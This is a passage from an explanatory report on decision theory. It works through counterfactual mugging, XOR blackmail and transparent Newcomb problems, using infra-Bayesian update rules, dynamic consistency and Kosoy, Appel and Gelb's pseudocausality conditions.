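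Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which swaps heads and tails, calculates the expected value of paying before the toss as 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. But an agent that has already seen heads in this report's version can't get the $10,000, so paying only loses it $100.

### Why causal and evidential agents refuse

A causal decision theorist who has seen heads refuses, because handing over $100 can't cause anything to happen on tails. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, because after updating on heads it expects to lose $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Yudkowsky's view that an agent who faces the problem repeatedly should pay, because this improves its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. Nesov rules out that reason by specifying that the offer is made only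 once.

An agent that knew about the game in advance could bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which it owes a third party $1,000 if it refuses. After signing, even a causal decision theorist would rather pay the $100. But in his story the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has to decide without a contract.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays anyway, because it chooses the policy that was best before the toss. A symmetric variant makes this look more reasonable. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that cares about the other outcome gains $9,900 for certain, and one that doesn't gets nothing. The variant supports caring about other outcomes, but it doesn't prove that an agent should pay in the original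 problem, where paying on heads loses $100.

The predictor need not be superhuman. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game, in which Alice draws a high or low card and may show it. If she always shows low cards, her opponent can infer that any card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide low ones too, even when showing the card in her hand would be better for her.

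### The worst case for each policy

An infra-Bayesian agent that chooses its policy before the toss also pays. Gelb measures outcomes as losses, from 0 for gaining $10,000 to 1 for losing $100. Breaking even has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. As before, Murphy hard-codes one of the two policies, and the predictor responds to that policy. In each cell below, the first term comes from heads and the second from tails.

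| | Payment hard-coded | Refusal hard-coded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Agent would refuse | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

If the hard-coded policy is wrong, the agent contradicts it on heads, and that half of the probability disappears. The other half remains because the agent makes no choice on tails. Murphy therefore loses only half of the probability when the prediction is wrong, rather than all of it as with the opaque box, so the loss on tails also matters.

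Against an agent that would pay, Murphy can inflict an expected loss of 0.495 with a wrong prediction of the agent's policy and 0.5 with a correct one. The gap is small because it is half the difference in loss between breaking even and losing $100. Murphy does better with the correct prediction whatever the stakes, as long as losing the payment is worse than breaking even.

### Why updating each distribution separately fails

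These calculations compare whole policies before the toss. An agent that learns also needs a way to revise its beliefs after an observation. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set.

In counterfactual mugging, this method makes the agent abandon its plan. Both candidates gave heads a probability of one half, so after heads the agent rescales that half to 1 and drops the tails branch. Paying now has a loss of 1 if Murphy hard-codes payment and 0 if he hard-codes refusal. In the same two cases, refusing has losses of 0 and 0.990. The worst-case loss is 1 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

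Kosoy and Appel show that the trouble doesn't depend on predictors. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which. In Copy, it gets a reward of 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". (Kosoy and Appel made the last reward 0, which produces a tie after heads. A reader suggested 0.1, which turns the tie into a reversal.)

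| | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Matches the coin | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The other two policies guarantee no more than 0.3, so the agent plans to say "tails" whatever it sees. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment separately. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in Copy and 0.1 in Reverse Heads, with a worst case of 0.1. Saying "tails" is worth 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads, with a worst case of 0. The agent therefore says "heads", even though its plan already accounted for the coin landing heads.

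The reversal occurs because Murphy's choice of environment affects both branches. Before the toss, Copy was not so bad for an agent that always says "tails", because the agent would earn a full reward if the coin landed tails. Once the agent forgets that branch, Copy looks much worse.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to store the value of the lost branches. They replace each distribution with an a-measure, short for affine measure. It is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure over histories and b is a constant of at least 0. The measure is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale factor λ. If U is the reward for a complete history, the a-measure gives it the value

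λE_μ[U] + b.

At the start, an ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. Suppose that the agent then observes a history h. For each a-measure, it keeps only the part of m on histories that continue h. It then takes the expected reward from the discarded histories and adds it to b:

m → m restricted to h,
b → b + the sum of m(x)U(x) over histories x that do not continue h.

The agent does not yet scale m back up, so a distribution that gave h a low probability now has a small m. Without the addition to b, Murphy would favour the distributions that had predicted badly.

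In the coin example, the agent would have said "tails" on tails, so b is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. After heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0.3 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan and says "tails".

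The last step is renormalisation, which puts the values back on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses two worst-case values, both calculated with the agent's behaviour outside h held fixed:

c = the value if everything after h were worth 0 and the agent continued in the least favourable way,
P = the value if everything after h were worth 1 and the agent continued in the most favourable way, minus c.

The agent subtracts c from every b, then divides both m and b by P. In full, the update is

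(m, b) → (m restricted to h, b + value outside h − c) / P.

P takes the place of the probability of h in Bayes' rule. With a single distribution in an ordinary environment, P equals that probability, c cancels the value added to b, and the result is ordinary conditioning. Aryal and colleagues use this to check their implementation of the rule. They also point out that the update is linear before renormalisation. It therefore adds no new corners to a set of a-measures, and their program only has to track the corners that can affect a worst case.

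### Counterfactual mugging after heads

The rule applies to counterfactual mugging with reward defined as 1 minus loss. Losing $100 has a reward of 0, breaking even about 0.010, and gaining $10,000 a reward of 1. The belief function assigns one distribution to each policy. If the agent would pay, it loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails, each with probability one half. If it would refuse, it breaks even on both.

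When the agent sees heads, it keeps a measure of 0.5 on the heads branch, whether its policy is to pay or to refuse. The tails branch was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to an agent that pays and 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.005 to one that refuses. These amounts go into b. For renormalisation, c is 0.005, which is what refusing would be worth if everything after heads were worth 0. If everything after heads were worth 1, paying would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so P is 1 − 0.005 = 0.995.

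| | Measure left on heads | b before renormalising | Total value | b after renormalising | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Agent refuses | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |

The agent pays. It knows that the coin landed heads and expects to lose $100, and the entire value of paying is in b.

The calculation depends on b differing between the two policies, which is possible because what happens on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. For the same reason, the agent has to renormalise all policies together. If it renormalised each one separately, it would subtract 0.5 from the value of paying and 0.005 from the value of refusing, then double the results. Paying would be worth 0 and refusing 0.010, so the agent would refuse, as an evidential decision theorist does.

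The update also works on the two candidates with hard-coded policies. Each candidate has its own b, the stored value from tails, which is 0.5 if Murphy hard-codes payment and 0.005 if he hard-codes refusal. The agent's choice on heads determines which candidate Murphy uses. If the agent refuses, it would reach Nirvana in the first candidate, so Murphy uses the second, and refusing is worth 0.010. If it pays, Murphy uses the first, and paying is worth 0.5.

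P measures how much is at stake after h, rather than the probability of h. The coin is fair, but P for heads is 0.995, because nearly everything the agent could gain or lose depends on what it would do on heads.

This matters when the agent has a prior over several hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel prove a version of Bayes' rule in which the agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by its P. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to counterfactual mugging and to a plain beggar who asks for $100 on heads and does nothing on tails. The beggar hypothesis has a P of 0.5, so after heads the weight on counterfactual mugging rises to about two thirds, although both hypotheses gave heads the same probability. If nothing the agent does after h matters under some hypothesis, that hypothesis has a P of 0 and the agent can ignore it from then on.

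### Dynamic consistency

Kosoy and Appel designed the rule to satisfy dynamic consistency, which means that an agent ranks its options after an observation as it would have ranked them in advance. Take two policies π and π′ that differ only in what they do after h. Write V for a policy's worst-case value before the update and V_h for its value afterwards. The theorem is that

if V_h(π) > V_h(π′), then V(π) > V(π′),

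and likewise with "<" or "=" in both places.

The reason is that the old and new values satisfy

V(π) = c + P × V_h(π).

If P is above zero, the update shifts and stretches the values without changing their order. The agent can therefore choose after each observation without making a complete plan first, and it will never want to depart from the plan it would have made. In counterfactual mugging, the value of paying before the update is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.4975, or about 0.5.

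One reader of the 2020 work asked why an agent that has seen heads should defer to its earlier self rather than conclude that its earlier ranking is out of date. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties later beliefs to a subjective starting point. She thinks consistency with the earlier self is especially useful for learning algorithms, because regret guarantees are defined relative to the prior. She also allowed exceptions when an earlier self has good reason to trust its later reasoning more than its own. An agent that learns by running computations may be in that position.

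This is a good defence of the rule as a tool for building learners. But the theorem shows only that the agent carries out its plan, and a causal decision theorist who refuses to pay doesn't dispute that the plan was worth $4,950 before the toss.

Another reader doubted whether agents with limited computing power need full consistency, because the usual arguments for it involve someone repeatedly exploiting an agent in similar situations. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, though she expected practical algorithms to use simpler rules that lose a little value. She has since said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule. She also credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with publishing an equivalent rule in 1993.

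### What the update needs to know

To stay dynamically consistent, an infra-Bayesian agent needs its utility function to update its beliefs, unlike a Bayesian agent, because it uses that function to calculate b. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same hypotheses and evidence will therefore hold different updated beliefs if they value the branches that the evidence ruled out differently.

The agent also needs to know what it would have done on those branches, because the right action after one observation depends on what it would have done after another. Suppose the agent in the coin example had planned to say "heads" if the coin landed tails. Then b would be 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. After heads, saying "heads" would have a worst case of 0.3 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". With a better plan for tails, it should say "tails" after heads.

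Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that real agents don't know their entire policy in this way. They offer the rule as a theoretical standard.

### Agreement with updateless decision theory

Paying in counterfactual mugging is what updateless decision theory recommends, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the agreement is general. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments. Their theorem says that one can always turn S into a belief function Θ for which

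the policies that maximise E_Θ(π)[U] = the policies that maximise inf over e in S of E_e[U under π].

Here inf is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when S is finite. If S contains a single environment, the right-hand side is the policy with the highest expected reward when that environment responds to it, which is the updateless choice. If S contains several environments, the agent picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward across them is highest. Kosoy and Appel call this maximin updateless decision theory. The resulting belief function may be an acausal hypothesis, which need not come from any set of ordinary environments.

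The theorem also requires the limit on how far ahead a predictor may look to hold uniformly across S. For any tolerance, there must be a single time after which changes to the policy alter present probabilities by less than that tolerance in every environment in S. A finite set meets this condition if each of its members does.

The maximin version can differ from an updateless agent that averages over environments. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of the original predictor. Paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing 10,000p dollars, so an agent that averages should pay if p is below about 33 per cent.

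If S contains both beings and the agent has no probabilities for them, both policies have a worst-case value of $0, paying against No-mega and refusing against the original predictor, so maximin does not favor either. An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior can avoid this tie by treating the two beings as separate hypotheses and averaging over them, which gives the same 33 per cent threshold.

*Embedded Agency* raises the broader difficulty that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Infra-Bayesianism eases this requirement, because a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. But the agent still needs a hypothesis that links its choice on heads to its payment on tails. Kosoy and Appel say their treatment of these decision problems is in a sense cheating, because it gives the agent the correct hypothesis at the start. They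 think the much more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a hypothesis by facing the problem repeatedly.

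## Blackmail by a predictor

Evidential decision theory does well in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, and causal decision theory does badly. The reverse is true in XOR blackmail. XOR means "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

An agent's house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether there are termites and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

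- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The letter explains all this. The agent receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version. An AI that trades shares sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million on the same terms. In the entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because the dilemma isn't what people normally mean by it. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

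### How often the letter arrives

If the agent's policy is to pay, the second statement is always false. The first is true whenever there are no termites, so the letter arrives 99 per cent of the time. If the policy is to refuse, the first statement is always false and the second is true whenever there are termites, so the letter arrives 1 per cent of the time.

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average cost |
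|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Agent would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The chance of termites is the same in both rows. The policy affects only who gets a letter, so refusing is better by $990 on average. In the share-trading version, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million.

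### Why evidential decision theory pays

An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter pays, because by paying it learns that there are no termites and loses $1,000, whereas by refusing it would learn that there are termites and lose $1,000,000.

A causal decision theorist assigns some probability q to there being termites, and paying can't change q. Refusing has an expected cost of 1,000,000q dollars, and paying costs $1,000 more whatever q is, so the theorist refuses.

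Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write evidential and causal decision theory as nearly identical formulas. Both average over the facts K that an act A has no causal influence on. Evidential decision theory weights each fact by Pr(K | A), and causal decision theory by Pr(K). Here K is whether there are termites. Once the agent has received the letter, Pr(termites | pay) is 0 and Pr(termites | refuse) is 1.

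One argument for paying is that everyone who gets the letter and pays has a sound house, while everyone who gets it and refuses has termites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an exchange, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which an anonymous correspondent put a version of this argument to Soares. The correspondent thought that never paying was the best strategy at the outset, but that paying was the best strategy for someone who will receive the letter.

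Soares replied that paying wastes $1,000 even then, because it has no effect on the termites. He listed four possible worlds, with or without the letter and with or without termites. If the agent would pay, the consistent worlds are those with only the letter or only termites, and if it would refuse, they are those with both or neither. The agent chooses between these pairs, but the chance of termites is the same in each.

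Comparing payers with refusers only among people who got the letter is misleading because the predictor selects the two groups differently. Suppose 100,000 homeowners would pay and 100,000 would refuse, and each group has 1,000 houses with termites. The predictor writes to the 99,000 payers without termites and to the 1,000 refusers with them. The comparison leaves out the 1,000 payers with termites because they get no letter.

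Suppose the predictor always knows whether there are termites but predicts the agent correctly only 99 per cent of the time. Once the letter arrives, the chance of termites is about 0.01 per cent if the agent pays and 50 per cent if it refuses, so an evidential decision theorist still pays. With these stakes, it pays whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3 per cent, even though refusing is the better policy at any accuracy.

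### Can evidential decision theory avoid paying?

The smoking lesion is an older counterexample to evidential decision theory. In this example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Its defenders reply that an agent aware of its own craving already has that evidence, so it learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

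Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that this defence doesn't work for XOR blackmail. However well the agent knows itself, the letter and its decision together determine whether there are termites. They add that the agent would pay even if it already knew it was going to pay. It refuses only if it gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because it then has no way to evaluate paying. Someone would first have to work out that refusing is the right answer and then convince the agent that it will refuse.

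The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "managing the news", or recommending acts for the good news they bring. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think Newcomb's problem establishes this, because functional decision theory also takes one box, without managing the news. They consider XOR blackmail better evidence, since causal and functional decision theory both refuse to pay, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor.

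In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light then flashes red with a probability of 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. If he pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, so under evidential decision theory he should pay to make the light less informative. As Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge, this result depends on a disputed view about how to update after memory loss. XOR blackmail does not depend on any such view.

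### The infra-Bayesian calculation

Gelb gives losing nothing a loss of 0, losing $1,000 a loss of 0.001 and losing $1,000,000 a loss of 1. Murphy chooses which policy to hard-code, and each choice produces one contribution. Against an agent that would pay, the two contributions are:

- **Payment hard-coded:** 0.99 on getting the letter and losing $1,000, and 0.01 on getting no letter and losing $1,000,000.
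- **Refusal hard-coded:** 0.99 on getting no letter and losing nothing.

The second contribution is missing a mass of 0.01, which belongs to the case where there are termites and the letter arrives. The agent pays in that case, but the hard-coded policy refuses, which is a contradiction.

Against an agent that would refuse, they are:

- **Refusal hard-coded:** 0.99 on getting no letter and losing nothing, and 0.01 on getting the letter and losing $1,000,000.
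- **Payment hard-coded:** 0.01 on getting no letter and losing $1,000,000.

This time the second contribution is missing 0.99, because the letter arrives whenever there are no termites and the agent contradicts the prediction by refusing. The worst cases are

loss of paying = max(0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, 0.99 × 0) = max(0.01099, 0) = 0.01099,
loss of refusing = max(0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, 0.01 × 1) = max(0.01, 0.01) = 0.01,

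so the agent refuses. Both values equal the true average costs, $10,990 and $10,000, divided by $1,000,000.

### Could Murphy gain from a wrong prediction?

The agent contradicts a wrong prediction only if the letter arrives, so, as in counterfactual mugging, a wrong prediction removes only part of the probability mass. Murphy would choose a wrong prediction if the remaining outcomes were bad enough.

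If the agent would pay, 99 per cent of the mass remains after a wrong prediction, but all of it is on the best outcome. If the agent would refuse, only 1 per cent remains, but because all of it is on the worst outcome, Murphy does exactly as well with the wrong prediction as with the right one.

Changing the numbers doesn't give Murphy a reason to mispredict. Let p be the chance of termites, d the loss from termites and c the loss from paying.

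| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | (1 − p)c + pd | 0 |
| Agent would refuse | pd | pd |

A wrong prediction is never better for Murphy, and refusing is always better for the agent by (1 − p)c. The tie in the second row depends on an undamaged house having a loss of exactly 0. If the scale included an outcome better than an undamaged house, that house would have a positive loss, and Murphy would strictly prefer the right prediction. Repeating the game also breaks the tie, because mass that disappears in one round is missing from every later round.

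Murphy can gain by mispredicting if the letter is useful. Suppose an agent that refuses to pay treats the house as soon as the letter arrives, which reduces the damage to $600,000. If Murphy predicts correctly, the agent's loss is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. If Murphy instead hard-codes payment as the prediction, no letter arrives when there are termites, the damage is the full $1,000,000, and the loss is 0.01. Murphy therefore mispredicts, and in a single game the agent overestimates what refusing will cost. It still refuses, because an agent that pays also gets no warning of termites and has a higher loss, 0.01099.

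### After the letter arrives

The infra-Bayesian update rule gives the same answer once the agent has the letter. If reward is defined as 1 minus loss, b holds the value of the branch without a letter.

| | Measure on the letter | Value after the letter | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901 | 0 | 0.98901 |
| Agent refuses | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0 = 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

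Renormalising changes nothing here, because c, the constant the rule subtracts, is 0 and P is 1. The agent refuses even though it can infer that its house has termites. All the value of refusing comes from the 99 per cent of cases in which no letter would have arrived.

An evidential decision theorist drops b and rescales each measure to 1. Paying is then worth 0.999 and refusing 0, so it pays.

### A blackmailer who can do harm

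An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it does so for a poor reason. Suppose the agent has termites, gets the letter and refuses. It believes that if it had paid, it would still have had both the letter and the termites. But then the predictor would have been wrong, and in this problem the predictor is never wrong.

They also describe a problem in which a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once it is running, causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because they prefer losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000, so she can safely blackmail them.

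The infra-Bayesian calculation favours refusing because refusing has the lower worst-case loss. An agent that would pay has a loss of 0.001 if Murphy hard-codes payment and 0 if he hard-codes refusal, because then the blackmailer does nothing. An agent that would refuse has a loss of 0 in both cases, since it contradicts the prediction in the first and gets no threat in the second.

If the blackmailer has probability ε of threatening an agent that would refuse, the loss from refusing rises to ε. The agent then refuses only if ε is below 0.001. Functional decision theory has the same threshold. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the error rate is 0.0009, so refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000.

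### The cosmic ray problem

Conditioning on one's own act can also mislead when there is no predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the cosmic ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. If a cosmic ray flips its decision, the agent also pays $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

An evidential decision theorist that is almost certain it will take the $1 does take it, because taking the $100 would probably mean a ray and a net loss of $900. A causal decision theorist with the same expectation takes the $100, so its expectation turns out to be wrong.

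This happens only if the agent is already almost certain that it won't choose the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a thousand, an evidential decision theorist takes the $1 only if its initial probability of choosing the $100 is below about 0.9 per cent. Above that, a ray is no longer a likely enough explanation for taking the $100.

In Appel's version, the rewards are 0.4 for left, 0.5 for right and 0 after a ray. An infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on which distributions are in its set.

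| Distributions in the set | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: goes left (0.999), or a ray sends it right (0.001) | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two: certainly goes left; certainly goes right and a ray hits | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two: intends left; intends right; a 0.001 chance of a ray in each | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

In the second row, if the agent goes right, the distribution in which it goes left becomes a contradiction worth 1, so Murphy chooses the other distribution, which is worth 0. Going left is correct here because going right actually causes the ray in this model.

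Appel notes that a contradiction makes an act look attractive only if every distribution in the set gives that act a low probability. If one distribution makes the act likely, Murphy can choose it, and the agent considers what the act would lead to. This is why Appel wants agents to have Knightian uncertainty about their own choices. An agent can look at what its beliefs predict and then do something else, so relative to those beliefs it resembles an adversary with more computing power.

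The agent's answer to XOR blackmail also depends on its hypothesis, which gives termites a probability of 1 per cent under both policies. Suppose the hypothesis were instead based only on records of people who had received the letter. In those records, every house whose owner refused to pay would have termites, and no house whose owner paid would. The worst-case loss would be 0.001 for paying and 1 for refusing, so an infra-Bayesian agent with this hypothesis would pay.

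## Transparent boxes, perfect prediction and the pseudocausality condition

The calculations so far work because an agent that Murphy predicts wrongly gets a chance to contradict the prediction. The agent can lose that chance if the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the predictor never errs.

### A box that stays empty

In this version, the agent looks into both boxes before it chooses. One box holds $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would take it and leave the $1,000. "One-boxing" means taking only the box that may hold the million, even if the agent sees that it is empty.

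A policy specifies one action for a full box and one for an empty box, so an agent that doesn't randomise has four policies. It can always one-box, one-box only if the box is full, one-box only if the box is empty, or always two-box. Omega responds only to the action for a full box. Always one-boxing and one-boxing only if the box is full both earn $1,000,000. Always two-boxing earns $1,000. One-boxing only if the box is empty earns nothing, because the agent finds the box empty and takes only that box.

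Causal and evidential decision theorists who saw a full box would take both boxes, since they would already know what is inside and the other box adds $1,000. Omega therefore never shows them a full box.

As before, Murphy hard-codes a policy, and a contradiction counts as the best possible result for the agent. The two policies that one-box on a full box share a column, because hard-coding either has the same effect.

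| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: one-boxes if full (box full) | Hard-coded: one-boxes only if empty (box empty) | Hard-coded: always two-boxes (box empty) | Worst case | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | Contradiction | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Contradiction | $0 | Contradiction | $0 | $0 |
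| Always two-box | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The calculation goes wrong in the second row, where the agent would one-box on seeing a full box but Murphy hard-codes always two-boxing. Omega therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent sees the empty box and takes both, as the hard-coded policy would. The two policies differ only in how they respond to a full box, which never appears, so the agent's actions never contradict the hard-coded policy.

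A bigger reward for contradictions would not help, because the chance of a contradiction here is zero. In counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, a wrong prediction always carries some chance of a contradiction.

The highest worst-case payoff in the table is $1,000, and two policies reach it. One would actually earn $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, but the calculation gives them the same value. It gives always one-boxing the lowest possible value, although that policy would also earn $1,000,000. Gelb points out that an agent can therefore learn to expect an empty box and have low regret on this model, whatever it would do with a full one.

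The two policies are worth the same under the predictor hypothesis, so even a slight doubt about the predictor can make the agent choose the worse one. Suppose the agent gives some weight, however small, to an ordinary environment in which the box is full half the time, whatever the agent would do. In that environment, always two-boxing earns $500 more on average than one-boxing only when the box is full. The agent therefore always two-boxes, and against a real Omega it earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

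Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure but only two policies. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. She will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. If Murphy hard-codes the prediction that he will refuse, she drives off, and he never reaches the town, where he could have proved the prediction wrong by paying. Whether or not his policy is to pay, his worst case is being left in the desert, so the calculation gives him no reason to be someone who pays.

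### Two definitions of pseudocausality

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 condition applies to belief functions. Write C(π) for the set of histories compatible with a policy π, meaning that every action in them is the one π would take. Write supp(m) for the histories to which a measure m gives positive probability. A belief function Θ satisfies Condition P, or pseudocausality, if for all policies π and π′,

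if (m, b) ∈ Θ(π) and supp(m) ⊆ C(π′), then (m, b) ∈ Θ(π′).

In words, anything that might happen if the agent follows π might also happen if it follows π′, provided that π′ would take the same actions as π in every situation that has a positive probability of arising. Ordinary environments satisfy this condition because their behavior doesn't depend on what a policy would do in situations they never produce.

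The natural belief function for the transparent boxes contains one outcome per policy:

- **Always one-box:** the box is full and the agent takes it for $1,000,000.
- **One-box only if full:** the same outcome.
- **One-box only if empty:** the box is empty and the agent takes it for $0.
- **Always two-box:** the box is empty and the agent takes both for $1,000.

An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full would take both boxes if it found the box empty. The outcome of always two-boxing is therefore compatible with its policy, so Condition P requires the policy's set to contain that outcome. The set doesn't contain it, so the belief function isn't pseudocausal. Adding the outcome lowers the policy's worst case from $1,000,000 to $1,000. Similarly, the outcome worth $0 must be added to the set for always one-boxing. With these additions, the worst cases are exactly those in the table.

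Gelb's 2025 condition applies to the decision problem itself and refers to which policies are best. Write ν for the policy-dependent environment and ν^π for the distribution over outcomes when it responds to π. The problem is pseudocausal if there is an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

A problem fails this test if, for every optimal policy, there is a worse policy that differs from it only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. This problem fails because both of its optimal policies have such a counterpart. One optimal policy is to one-box only if the box is full. Always two-boxing differs from it only when the box is full, which an agent that always two-boxes never sees. The other optimal policy is to always one-box. The worse policy of one-boxing only if the box is empty also differs from it only when the box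 is full, and an agent following that worse policy never sees a full box either.

Gelb proves that if a problem meets her condition, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee in her model converges to the true optimal loss as the agent discounts the future less and less. Any family of policies that is optimal for the model in this limit is then also optimal for the real problem.

Gelb's condition can hold when Condition P fails, because only Gelb's depends on the payoffs. Suppose the box Omega fills could hold only $500. Always two-boxing would then be the single best policy, with a payoff of $1,000, and no other policy leads to an outcome compatible with it. So Gelb's condition holds, and the infra-Bayesian agent correctly takes both boxes. Condition P still fails, because changing the amount of money doesn't change which outcomes are compatible with which policies.

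### When the prediction concerns an empty box

In another transparent version, Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. An agent that follows this policy always finds the box full and gets $1,001,000.

Murphy can't lower this policy's expected utility. The last column below covers both policies that two-box on an empty box, because hard-coding either one has the same effect.

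| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: always one-boxes (box full) | Hard-coded: one-boxes only if empty (box full) | Hard-coded: two-boxes if empty (box empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Contradiction | $1,001,000 | Contradiction | $1,001,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |
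| Always two-box | Contradiction | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy could hurt an agent that one-boxes on an empty box only by showing it an empty box, but the agent would then contradict the prediction by one-boxing. For each of the four policies, the worst-case value equals the true value.

Gelb's condition holds in this problem. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty would neither take only the full box nor take both boxes when one is empty, while the other three policies lead to one of those two outcomes.

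Condition P fails if each policy's belief set again contains only its true outcome. Always one-boxing leads to a full box and a payoff of $1,000,000. That outcome is also compatible with the policy of one-boxing only if the box is full, but this policy's set contains only the outcome worth $1,000. Condition P requires the set to include the $1,000,000 outcome too. Adding it is harmless, because Murphy can still choose the $1,000 outcome and prefers it. Likewise, the set for always two-boxing gains an outcome worth $1,001,000, which Murphy doesn't choose.

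In the AXRP interview, Kosoy called problems like this one effectively pseudocausal. What the agent would do in a situation of probability zero can affect it, but only in one direction.

Gelb's condition is enough when each policy leads to one certain outcome. Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy π* from her definition, and Murphy hard-codes some other policy. Either the agent contradicts the hard-coded policy, which is the best possible result, or the agent gets exactly the outcome that policy would have led to. By the condition, that outcome is as good as the one π* leads to, so Murphy can't make π* worth less than its true value. No other policy can be worth more than its true value, because Murphy can always predict it correctly, so π* still comes out best.

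If chance is involved, Murphy can gain from mispredicting in a single game, as he did when the homeowner in XOR blackmail used the letter as a warning. Gelb's theorem therefore concerns the long run.

### Which problems pass

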